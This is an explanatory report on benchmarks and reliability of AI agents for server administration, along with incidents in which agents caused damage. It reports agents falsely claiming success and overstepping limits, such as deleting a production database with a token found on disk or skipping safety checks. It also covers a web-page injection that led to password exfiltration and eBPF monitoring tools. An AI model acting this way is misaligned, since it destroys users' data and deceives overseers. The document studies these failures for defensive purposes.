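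Version 3.0 replaced the tasks with 74 new, harder ones in July 2026 because the leading models' scores had bunched together. In August, version 4.0 removed eight of these and changed about 20 others. It dropped two of the eight because current models solved them every time, and two because models refused them.

In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* includes newer models and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1 percent. The gap between first and third place is about two tasks out of 66, so their order could easily change.

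Snorkel AI also gives the total cost of each evaluation. The reported percentages are consistent with five attempts per task, or 330 in all. If so, Opus 5.5 used about 24 million tokens and cost about $14 per attempt, or $22 per successful attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 58.2 percent of attempts, at about $3 per success. Both models ran at maximum effort in their own companies' harnesses, which explains part of the increase over version 2.1. Even so, a task on which Opus 5.5 uses 24 million tokens is very different from routine work such as installing a web server.

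### Reading a leaderboard

A Terminal-Bench score means little without the version number. Claude Opus 5 solved 84.6 percent of the tasks in version 2.1, 42.7 percent in version 3.0 and 53.9 percent in version 4.0. Version 4.0 changed the time and memory limits as well as the tasks, so the rise from version 3.0 isn't evidence of a better model.

Test settings can matter just as much. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI at 83.4 percent, while Vals AI measured 57.3 percent for the same model and harness. Different effort settings are a plausible reason, since Vals AI's runs with Codex took about half as long as its runs with Terminus 2. Yang and colleagues found that even the input connection can change how models rank, and repeated attempts at the same task can end differently.

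Refusals also affect scores, though the headline figures don't show this. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an older Claude model took over whenever Fable declined a request that seemed related to cyberattacks or biology. Counting the tasks where this happened as failures lowers Fable's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.0 to 79.0 percent. On SRE Bench, a test of keeping online services running, the older model took over in 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those as failures lowers the score from 22.9 to 10.7 percent. An administrator whose harness has no substitute model would get results closer to the lower figures.

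### SREGym: repairing a running system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services available. In each of its 90 problems, an agent has to find and repair a fault while the system is running. The services run on Kubernetes, software that starts containers across a group of machines and replaces containers that fail.

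The faults include wrong port numbers, missing settings, software bugs, overload and disk read errors. In half of the test conditions, SREGym also caused harmless disturbances, such as a brief network delay or the restart of an unrelated container. The agent can read logs and measurements and change the system, but nobody tells it which service is at fault.

The agent first submits a diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis needs at least seven favorable answers to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert in 95 percent of cases. After the agent attempts a repair, software checks whether the fault is gone and users' requests succeed again.

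| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Repaired | Both | Both, with disturbances | Mean time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% | 11.7 min |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 12.9 min |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% | 6.3 min |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 22.5 min |

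Stratus is an agent designed for this work. The times come from the runs without disturbances, and a run that reached the limit counts as 30 minutes. Clark and colleagues report tokens but not cost.

Disturbances mainly affected diagnosis. Agents tended to pursue the first unusual thing they noticed, and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real fault because it didn't fit. They still repaired the system in 22 to 62 percent of the cases they misdiagnosed. Some recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and others kept trying fixes until the symptom disappeared.

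Thirteen problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks didn't cover. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2 percent of these, compared with 60.8 percent of the problems taken from older benchmarks. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code never suggested examining the disk and attributed the failure to the application in every run. With only thirteen problems, though, the percentages are unstable. Claude Code did better on them with disturbances (48.7 percent) than without, which is unlikely to be a real benefit.

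A repair test has to check whether the fault is gone, not just whether the alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an older benchmark, repeatedly restarting containers "solved" 8 of 18 repair problems. The restarts cleared the alert but left the fault in place. An administrator who judges an agent by whether the monitoring page has turned green could also mistake an unrepaired fault for a fixed one.

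### SRE-Marathon: faults that overlap

SREGym gives the agent one problem at a time. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), about 60 faults arrive over an hour, with around six active at once on average. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it 110 seconds to work. The agent can keep notes between runs. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent has repaired it.

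An agent earns a third of a point for linking an alert to a fault, another third for also identifying the faulty service and file or setting, and the last third for repairing it in time:

```
score = 100 * (1 - d/2) * average of (a + a*b + a*b*c) / 3
```

Here a, b and c are each 1 if the agent completed the corresponding stage for a fault and 0 otherwise. If the agent attempted a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, d is 1, which halves the score. No agent attempted a forbidden action.

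Tian and colleagues also measured damage and delay. Out-of-scope actions affect services unrelated to the incident. The disruption column gives failed and slow user requests as a percentage of those in a run where nobody intervened, so a figure above 100 percent means the agent made service worse for users. The table shows seven of the 19 combinations.

| Method | Model | Score | Faults repaired | Median time to detect | Out-of-scope actions | Disruption | Cost per run |
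|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 188 s | 1.4% | 92% | $0.72 |
| Runbook | None | 33.5 | 2.4% | 167 s | 2.8% | 111% | – |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 1.7% | 184 s | 0% | 85% | $0.31 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 0.6% | 189 s | 21.7% | 87% | $4.02 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 200 s | 1.5% | 151% | $0.46 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 2.3% | 203 s | 10.4% | 86% | $1.81 |
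| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 0% | 360 s | 0% | 81% | $0.84 |

Only one combination beat Runbook, a set of fixed rules without a language model. That combination, Keep-agent, also uses rules to group the alerts and calls the model only once per visit. ReAct, which uses the ordinary agent loop, cost more than five times as much as Keep-agent with the same model and scored lower.

Almost no method repaired any faults in time, partly because of the schedule. Detecting a fault typically took about three minutes, and some faults lasted only four minutes, which left no time for another visit. In a lighter test with five faults per run, ReAct handled 16.7 percent of faults from alert to repair, compared with none in the full version. The lighter test also differed in other ways, so the smaller number of faults may not explain the whole improvement.

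The median repair times, between about 7 and 13 minutes, come from very few successful repairs. Even the method with the best repair rate fixed roughly four faults across the three applications. Similar caution applies to the disruption figures, because they ranged from 77 to 151 percent for methods that repaired nothing.

An agent can understand a fault and still be too slow to repair it. In one case, a service had received a wrong version label, and the fix was to roll back to the previous version. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and an edit that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It reached the right command two minutes before the fault expired, too late for the repair to take effect.

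Both studies used older or cheaper models than the leaders on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and SRE-Marathon limited spending to $8 per run. Their scores are better evidence of what makes operations work difficult than of what the strongest agents can do in December 2026.

### Which tasks are routine?

TerminalWorld is the closest of these benchmarks to routine administration. Its categories for system administration, networking, file storage, databases and environment setup contain 406 of the 1,530 tasks, or 27 percent. It also includes puzzles, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

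Terminal-Bench 2.1 mixes some administration tasks with small technical projects, and version 4.0 consists mainly of difficult projects. Because the developers remove tasks that all current models solve, scores on the newer version will stay well below 100 percent even if agents become almost perfect at ordinary work. SREGym and SRE-Marathon test agents on incidents, where the repair may be a routine command, such as one that corrects a port number, but the agent has to work out which command is needed.

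None of these benchmarks gives a pass rate for a large set of simple chores like the nginx installation. The best indications are the 87.5 percent that older models averaged on environment setup and the 87.6 percent that Opus 5.5 scored on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Current agents probably do better on simple chores, since both figures include harder tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | What it scores | Cost and time | Best result |
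|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalWorld, Verified set | Partly routine, partly specialist work and puzzles | Final state | Both | 62.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 in Terminus 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Small technical projects, some administration | Final state | Both | 87.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 in Terminus 2 (Vals AI) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long, difficult projects | Files the agent produces | Both | 67.2%, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis) |
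| SREGym | Single incidents | Diagnosis and recovery of a live system | Time and tokens | 60.7% for both together, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SRE-Marathon | Overlapping incidents | Linking alerts, finding causes and repairing in time | Both, plus out-of-scope actions | 41.3 out of 100, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 |

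## Whether the same task succeeds every time

Claude Opus 5.5's score of 87.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an average over 89 tasks. An administrator who wants one task done on 200 servers needs to know how often the agent completes that task. Suppose the task is to install nginx, and an agent always solves 98 out of 100 tasks and never solves the other two. The agent will succeed on all 200 servers if installing nginx is one of the 98, and on none of them otherwise. Another agent with the same average might solve every task 98 percent of the time, which would leave about four of the servers without a working site.

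### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at a task: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. An administrator with many servers needs pass^k, because every server gets its own run and each run has to work.

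Both can be estimated from n recorded runs with c successes:

```
pass@k: 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has an estimated pass@2 of 100 percent and a pass^2 of 60 percent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, notes that the pass^2 estimate predicts new attempts only if they are independent and the setup stays the same. A model update halfway through a rollout would change the setup.

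A benchmark's pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts, can be much higher than its average score raised to the power k, because some tasks are much easier than others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, including IT requests such as granting an employee access to an application, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and solved 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5 percent on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03 percent of them all 20 times.

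### The arithmetic for 200 servers

An agent that succeeds on 98 percent of runs will fail, on average, on 4 of 200 servers. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 percent. For an even chance of no failures, the agent would have to succeed 99.65 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, it could fail only about once in 3,900 runs. If a task runs every night on one server, a 98 percent success rate means about seven failures a year.

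A short trial can't establish a very high success rate. An agent that succeeds only 55 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row, and one that succeeds 86 percent of the time has the same chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. Even after 200 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent.

### When failures share a cause

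Servers in a fleet often share a package source, network and instruction, so their failures may not be independent. The table compares three situations with the same expected number of failures.

| Cause | Expected failures | Chance that all 200 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an independent mistake in 2% of runs | 4 | 1.8% |
| The task always fails on four servers with an old Ubuntu version | 4 | 0% |
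| There is a 2% chance that the package source is down during the whole rollout | 4 | 98% |

The remedy depends on the cause of the failures. If the mistakes are independent, retrying the four failed servers reduces the expected number of failures to 0.08. Retrying doesn't help on the old Ubuntu servers, and after an outage it helps only once the package source is back.

A trial on a few servers also catches some kinds of failure better than others. A trial on five servers would reveal a package source that is already down, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of catching a mistake that occurs independently in 2 percent of runs. It would reveal the Ubuntu problem if the administrator included every version instead of choosing servers at random.

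Repeated runs in other fields suggest that agents' failures are often concentrated in particular tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reported an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71 for coding agents' outcomes in all four settings, which means that roughly 71 percent or more of the variation was between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It solved 42 tasks all five times, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Its pass@1 was 87.2 percent and its pass@5 was 88.0 percent, so repeating the failed tasks gained almost nothing.

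Benchmarks usually start each attempt at a task from the same initial state, so their results don't reflect the variation among real servers, which differ in age, contents and earlier repairs.

### Why multiplying per-step success rates misleads

A common calculation treats an agent's run as a chain in which every step has to succeed. With a 95 percent success rate per step, a run of 15 steps would succeed 0.95^15 = 46 percent of the time. This is reasonable for a process that can't correct itself, but an agent can read an error message and try something else. If it notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, and each step goes wrong with probability e, a better approximation for n steps is:

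```
P(success) = (1 - e*(1-r))^n
```

If each step has a 5 percent chance of error and the agent fixes 90 percent of its errors, a 15-step run succeeds 93 percent of the time. In the original calculation, which leaves out recovery, checking the work also wrongly lowers the success rate. A request for the finished page counts only as one more step that could fail, although it may reveal a fault that the agent can fix.

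The corrected formula is still only a rough guide, because errors aren't independent. An agent that misreads which Ubuntu version it is using may choose several wrong commands in a row. An agent is also much more likely to repair an error that produces a message than a wrong result that doesn't. Running the whole task repeatedly and checking the final state each time measures the success rate without the formula.

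### Repeated runs of terminal tasks

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent results. It examines public runs of five models on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five runs per task, and excludes runs that failed because of the infrastructure. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Solved in the earliest run | Solved in every run |
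|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56.1% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.8% | 12.1% |

Of the 180 successes in the earliest runs, 68 were followed by at least one failure on the same task. Fable 5.1 solved more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol in the earliest run, but there were fewer tasks that it solved every time, so the better model for a single attempt may not be the better one for a fleet of machines. The runs came from leaderboard submissions with different harnesses and settings, which may explain some of the differences. An agent would probably repeat a routine nginx installation more reliably than these tasks.

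Learning from failures can make an agent more consistent. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen agent write a lesson after each failure. They then used the lesson to train a small add-on to the model for use on the same or similar tasks. Over three runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, this raised the average success rate from 51.7 to 65.5 percent. On Claw-Eval, a set of tasks with simulated email, calendars and business services, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 51.6 to 64.6 percent. Some of the gain may come from retries, which the method allows after a failure. The method also needs a way to detect failures, which on a real server means somebody has to write a check.

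Models with similar average success rates can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success. In the business tasks that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3 percent of attempts and Kimi K3 in 57.4 percent. But Astra solved 46.9 percent of the tasks all 20 times, compared with 17.6 percent for Kimi. In most failed runs of both models, the agent didn't recover from an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search.

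An agent's overall benchmark score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100 over five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 web-page tasks and got a pass rate of 52.5 percent both times, but 17.3 percent of the tasks had different outcomes in the two runs.

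### Measuring more than success

An agent can succeed every time and still be unpredictable in what it does or costs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether identical runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs |
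| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

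Consistency has three parts, with trajectory consistency measured in two ways. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

```
outcome            = average of (2p - 1)^2
trajectory (types) = 1 - average JSD(i, j)
trajectory (order) = 1 - average of edits(i, j) / longer length
resource           = exp(-average of standard deviation / mean)
```

In the outcome formula, p is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent solves it every time, 0.36 if it solves it four times, and 0.04 if it solves it three times. A task that the agent never solves also scores 1, so readers also need the pass rate to interpret the score.

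The trajectory formulas compare every pair of runs, i and j, on the same task. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if both runs use each type of action in the same proportions. The order formula counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose one nginx run installs the package, writes the configuration, tests it, restarts the server and requests the page. Another does the same but tests the configuration last. The two runs score 1 for types and 0.6 for order, since moving one of five actions takes two edits. The order matters here because the second run restarts the server with an untested configuration.

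The resource consistency score depends on how much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. Zheng, Yang and colleagues timed three runs of one programming task at 402, 222 and 259 seconds, which would score roughly three quarters on time alone.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Results varied between runs even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero where possible.

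Overall reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes remained inconsistent. From run to run, agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

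The outcome formula may explain part of that last result. A weaker model that never solves a task scores 1 on it, while a better model that solves it in three of five runs scores 0.04. Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to injected tool faults, but the published code retries a faulty call before passing the error to the agent, so some faults cleared without any action by the agent. Rewording the instruction caused larger differences between models. An administrator can avoid that source of variation by sending exactly the same text to every server.

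Measuring reliability separately would be unnecessary if models were capable enough to succeed every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this requires near-perfect accuracy, which current models don't reach on realistic benchmarks. Strong agents may be close to it on routine chores. GPT-6 Astra's nearly identical results on the 50 desktop tasks support this, but the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results show that the same can't be assumed for difficult work. Neither study has enough runs to distinguish a 98 percent success rate from the 99.97 percent that a large fleet might need.

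### Two successful runs, two different servers

Even if all 200 runs pass the same test, the servers may be configured differently. One agent might put the nginx settings in `/etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf`, while another edits the package's default site file. Both sites answer on port 8080. If a colleague later changes the port by editing `site.conf` on every server, the change will fail on the servers without that file.

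Agents that type the same command can still install different package versions. For example, `apt-get install -y nginx` installs the preferred version available from the configured package sources, and that version may change from one day to the next. Benchmark developers have the same problem. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why 28 Terminal-Bench tasks needed repair for version 2.1. In 43 percent of them, at least one cause was a change in something outside the task, such as a package version, a public interface or a web page. They removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise pinned its version.

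For an auditor, such differences mean that inspecting one server says little about the others. They also complicate security work, because a newly discovered flaw may affect only some of the versions in use. An administrator can record the relevant state after each run:

```
dpkg-query -W > packages.txt
nginx -T > nginx-config.txt
systemctl is-enabled nginx > boot.txt
```

A record of a server's end state can include a list of its packages and their versions, along with the output of `nginx -T`, which prints all the configuration files that nginx loads. Comparing these records between servers with `diff` reveals differences that a request for the page would miss. A simple measure of end-state consistency is the share of pairs of successful runs whose records match, apart from intended differences such as server names.

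Measuring trajectory consistency, or whether agents take the same steps, can't replace comparing the resulting servers. Two agents may take different steps and produce identical servers, or run identical commands a week apart and install different software versions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) comes closer to this comparison, but for programming. It reports 52 runs of one task for each pairing tested and uses a continuous measure of the finished product instead of a pass or fail.

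An instruction that names the configuration file and the package version can prevent some differences between runs, as long as the package source still offers that version. A fixed script prevents more by keeping the commands the same.

### How often agents falsely claim success

The four expected failures on 200 servers are easier to repair if the agents report them. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, where software compares the final database with the correct one. Agents falsely claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failed runs. They did so in 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This difference is consistent with outside checks preventing false claims, but one telecom test can't establish that they do.

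The share also varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, agents claimed success in 75.8 percent of the failed runs in which they reported a status. The models tested there were much older, and the figure leaves out agents that always reported success or stopped without reporting.

Newer models still make false claims. Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders on 97 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and confirmed 17 false claims by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol made clearly fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol.

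Advani also tested whether software could detect false claims of success from the text of a run. Classifiers based on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that weren't in their training data. This means that, given a random false success and a random genuine one, they rated the false one as more likely to be false about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Language models acting as judges reached at most 0.65, apparently because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success.

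When the classifier flagged a tenth of the τ²-bench runs, it found 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge found 13 percent of them. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, so a new kind of work needs its own labeled examples.

The 0.95 that Advani reports for AppWorld doesn't show how well a classifier could find the few broken servers among 200 reported successes. The test contained no successful runs, so the classifier only had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had admitted.

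Administrators can often avoid the classification problem by testing the result directly. A short script can request the page from all 200 servers, without any model calls, and find every server where the site isn't responding. It would also catch false successes caused by closed input if the skipped action affected the page. A text classifier makes more sense when the result is hard to test.

### What counts as good enough

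The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failed run leaves behind. An agent might free disk space by deleting downloaded package files with `apt-get clean`. The server can download the files again, and a failed run usually leaves the disk as full as before. If each run has a 90 percent chance of success and only the failed servers are retried, an average of 20 out of 200 servers would still need cleaning after the first attempt, about two after the second and 0.2 after the third. This assumes that failures are independent and that a script checks the free space each time. Pass@3, which requires at least one success in three attempts, is a reasonable standard for this task. It would not be reasonable if the agent might delete customer files or the only copy of a log, because another attempt wouldn't bring them back.

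Changing a production database can require much higher reliability. Suppose an agent saves $50 of an administrator's time per run, and a harmful mistake would cost $100,000 in lost data and downtime. The agent is worth using only if it makes such a mistake less than once in 2,000 runs. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 6,000 test runs without a harmful mistake, on databases that closely resemble the real one.

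This calculation should use the rate of harmful mistakes, not of all failures. An agent that stops before changing anything in 10 percent of runs may be safer than one that completes 99 percent of runs and corrupts data in the other 1 percent. Rabanser and colleagues similarly contrast two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

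They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. If a database administrator reads each proposed change before it runs, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may still save time. The same success rate would be unacceptable for an agent that applies changes unattended overnight. Since few organizations can run 6,000 realistic trials, an administrator would do better to limit the damage from mistakes, for example by testing changes on a copy of the database and confirming that a backup can be restored.

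## Damage during routine tasks, and how agent actions are recorded and checked

An agent can do serious damage during a task that seems almost risk-free. In the best-documented recent case, an agent working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) deleted a company's production database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

### Three reported incidents

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine staging task when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found an access token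 in a file on the user's machine and used it to send one request, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's programming interface (API). The token was valid for everything in the account, and the volume held production data.

The deletion took about nine seconds, and PocketOS's founder described 30 hours of disruption. When the volume was deleted, PocketOS could no longer see its own backups either. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive and the founder were in contact.

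This evidence is good because the customer and the provider agree on what happened, although they disagree about who should have prevented it. The accounts differ on smaller details. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to April 24, while Leib's account implies April 25. Leib also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

The second case is closer to ordinary administration, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In November 2026 the GitHub user lasertiger reported that Codex, when told to reboot a server, destroyed systemd and containers, ran "random scripts" and caused more than $10,000 in costs (*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). The agent was using GPT-6 Sol at medium effort on a Linux server at Amazon. Damaging systemd normally requires administrator rights, so the agent probably had them. This is one user's account,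 and finding out which step did the damage and what the agent was trying to do would require the command log.

The third case probably didn't involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series (summarized in Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but the series had to be edited again and its premiere moved from November to 2027.

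| | PocketOS | Codex reboot | Television edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rights | Token for the whole account | Probably administrator rights | Server access claimed, AI involvement denied |
| Wrong belief about the target | Took a production volume for a staging one | Not established | Not established |
| Stronger measures after a failure | Deletion after a credential error | Not established | Not established |
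| Weak backups | Deletion also hid the customer's backups | Not established | Backup failed |

Only PocketOS clearly shows all four features, but an internal log at Anthropic contains more examples of the first three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that began searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A third retried a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager because the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized.

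These cases also show why a retry limit isn't enough. Repeating a failed command mostly wastes money, but an agent that tries a more powerful command instead can destroy something.

### What a command log leaves out

Suppose the nginx server from the earlier example also hosts a shop on port 8090, configured in `/etc/nginx/conf.d/shop.conf`. The company has its own script for setting up a site, and the agent runs it with administrator rights:

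```
/usr/local/bin/deploy-site 8080
```

The harness logs this line and an exit status of 0. The script contains these commands:

```
set -e
rm -f /etc/nginx/conf.d/*.conf
echo "server { listen $1; root /srv/site; }" > /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
nginx -t
systemctl restart nginx
```

The `rm` line was harmless when every server hosted a single site. Here it deletes the shop's configuration, and the restart takes the shop offline. The command log would look the same if the script had no `rm` line. An agent could read the script first, but the script might call other scripts or a compiled program.

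Four layers of records are available after this run, and each has a different gap:

| Layer | What it shows here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The instruction, the choice of script and the claim that the site is up | Anything the agent didn't notice or mention |
| The harness's command log | `deploy-site 8080`, its output and its exit status | The commands inside the script |
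| Operating-system records | `rm` deleted `shop.conf` | Whether anybody wanted the shop removed |
| The state of the services | Port 8080 works and port 8090 refuses connections | Which command was responsible |

The transcript is the only layer that contains the agent's stated reasons, but reasons written after an accident are weak evidence. The PocketOS founder quoted the agent as admitting that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only. A model can produce a plausible confession when a user demands one, even if it doesn't match what led to the action. The tool call and the text the model wrote before it are better evidence.

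A command log also has to record the commands the harness ran, because these may differ from the ones the model requested. The Windows tests of Claude Code showed that a shell tool can change a command before it reaches the program.

Linux's audit system can fill the gap about the script. With these two lines, the administrator starts recording changes to the nginx configuration and later prints the records:

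```
auditctl -w /etc/nginx -p wa -k nginx
ausearch -k nginx -i
```

Each record includes the program, the user, the process ID and the parent process ID, so it would link the deletion of `shop.conf` to `rm` and `rm` to the script. The record doesn't preserve the deleted text. An administrator should also send the records to another machine, because an agent that wipes a disk will also erase any logs stored there.

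### Linking system events to the model's output

A busy server produces many such records, and most have nothing to do with the agent. Several research groups have built tools that link the records to the agent using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two such programs. One copies the text the agent exchanges with its model, just before encryption or just after decryption. The other records when the agent or any of its child processes starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection.

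The tool then matches actions to model replies in three ways. It traces each process back to the agent, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and compares file names and commands in the reply with those in the system calls. A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behavior. This requires no changes to the harness.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming jobs, with three runs each with and without the tool. With the tool, compiling a project took 0.4 percent longer, exploring a repository 3.4 percent longer and writing code 4.9 percent longer, an average of 2.9 percent. The compilation figure is probably the most informative, because compiling generates many system events and little model traffic. In the other two jobs, a slightly longer model reply could account for the difference of one to four seconds.

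The evidence on detection is more limited. In one case, a web page tricked an agent into sending a password file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model recognized the attack from those. In another case, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating a search with the same invalid arguments. These case studies don't measure how often problems are missed or false alarms occur.

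Tracing child processes can miss an agent's administrative work when another process starts it. If the agent writes a script and schedules it for the night, the scheduler starts it, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent. Tracing also misses a copy started with `systemd-run`, because systemd launches it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model and having the kernel pass the label on to processes, files and network connections. The label can stay on a file until a different process runs it. The average overhead is below 8 percent, and in case studies the tool traced delayed attacks back to the exchange that caused them. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also follows activity from a process to a file and then to whatever later reads it, but concentrates on files.

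For a single server, the audit system is probably enough, because the administrator knows which directories matter. Automatic linking becomes useful when several agents share a machine or when nobody knows in advance what to watch. Either way, the records only help explain damage after it happens, so preventing it requires checking commands before they run.

### Narrow rights and allow lists

Restricting what the agent's account can do is the check that depends least on anyone's judgment. On the nginx server, the agent could have an ordinary account that may write to `site.conf`, plus this rule for `sudo`:

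```
agent ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/sbin/nginx -t, /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx
```

It can then test the configuration and restart the server, but it can't delete `shop.conf`, directly or through `deploy-site`. The rule has to include the arguments. Permission to run `apt-get` with any arguments would be nearly full control, because packages contain scripts that run with administrator rights.

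Tokens for online services need the same care. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its interface didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Fortune (2025) reported that after an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a production database in July 2025, the company automatically separated development databases from production ones.

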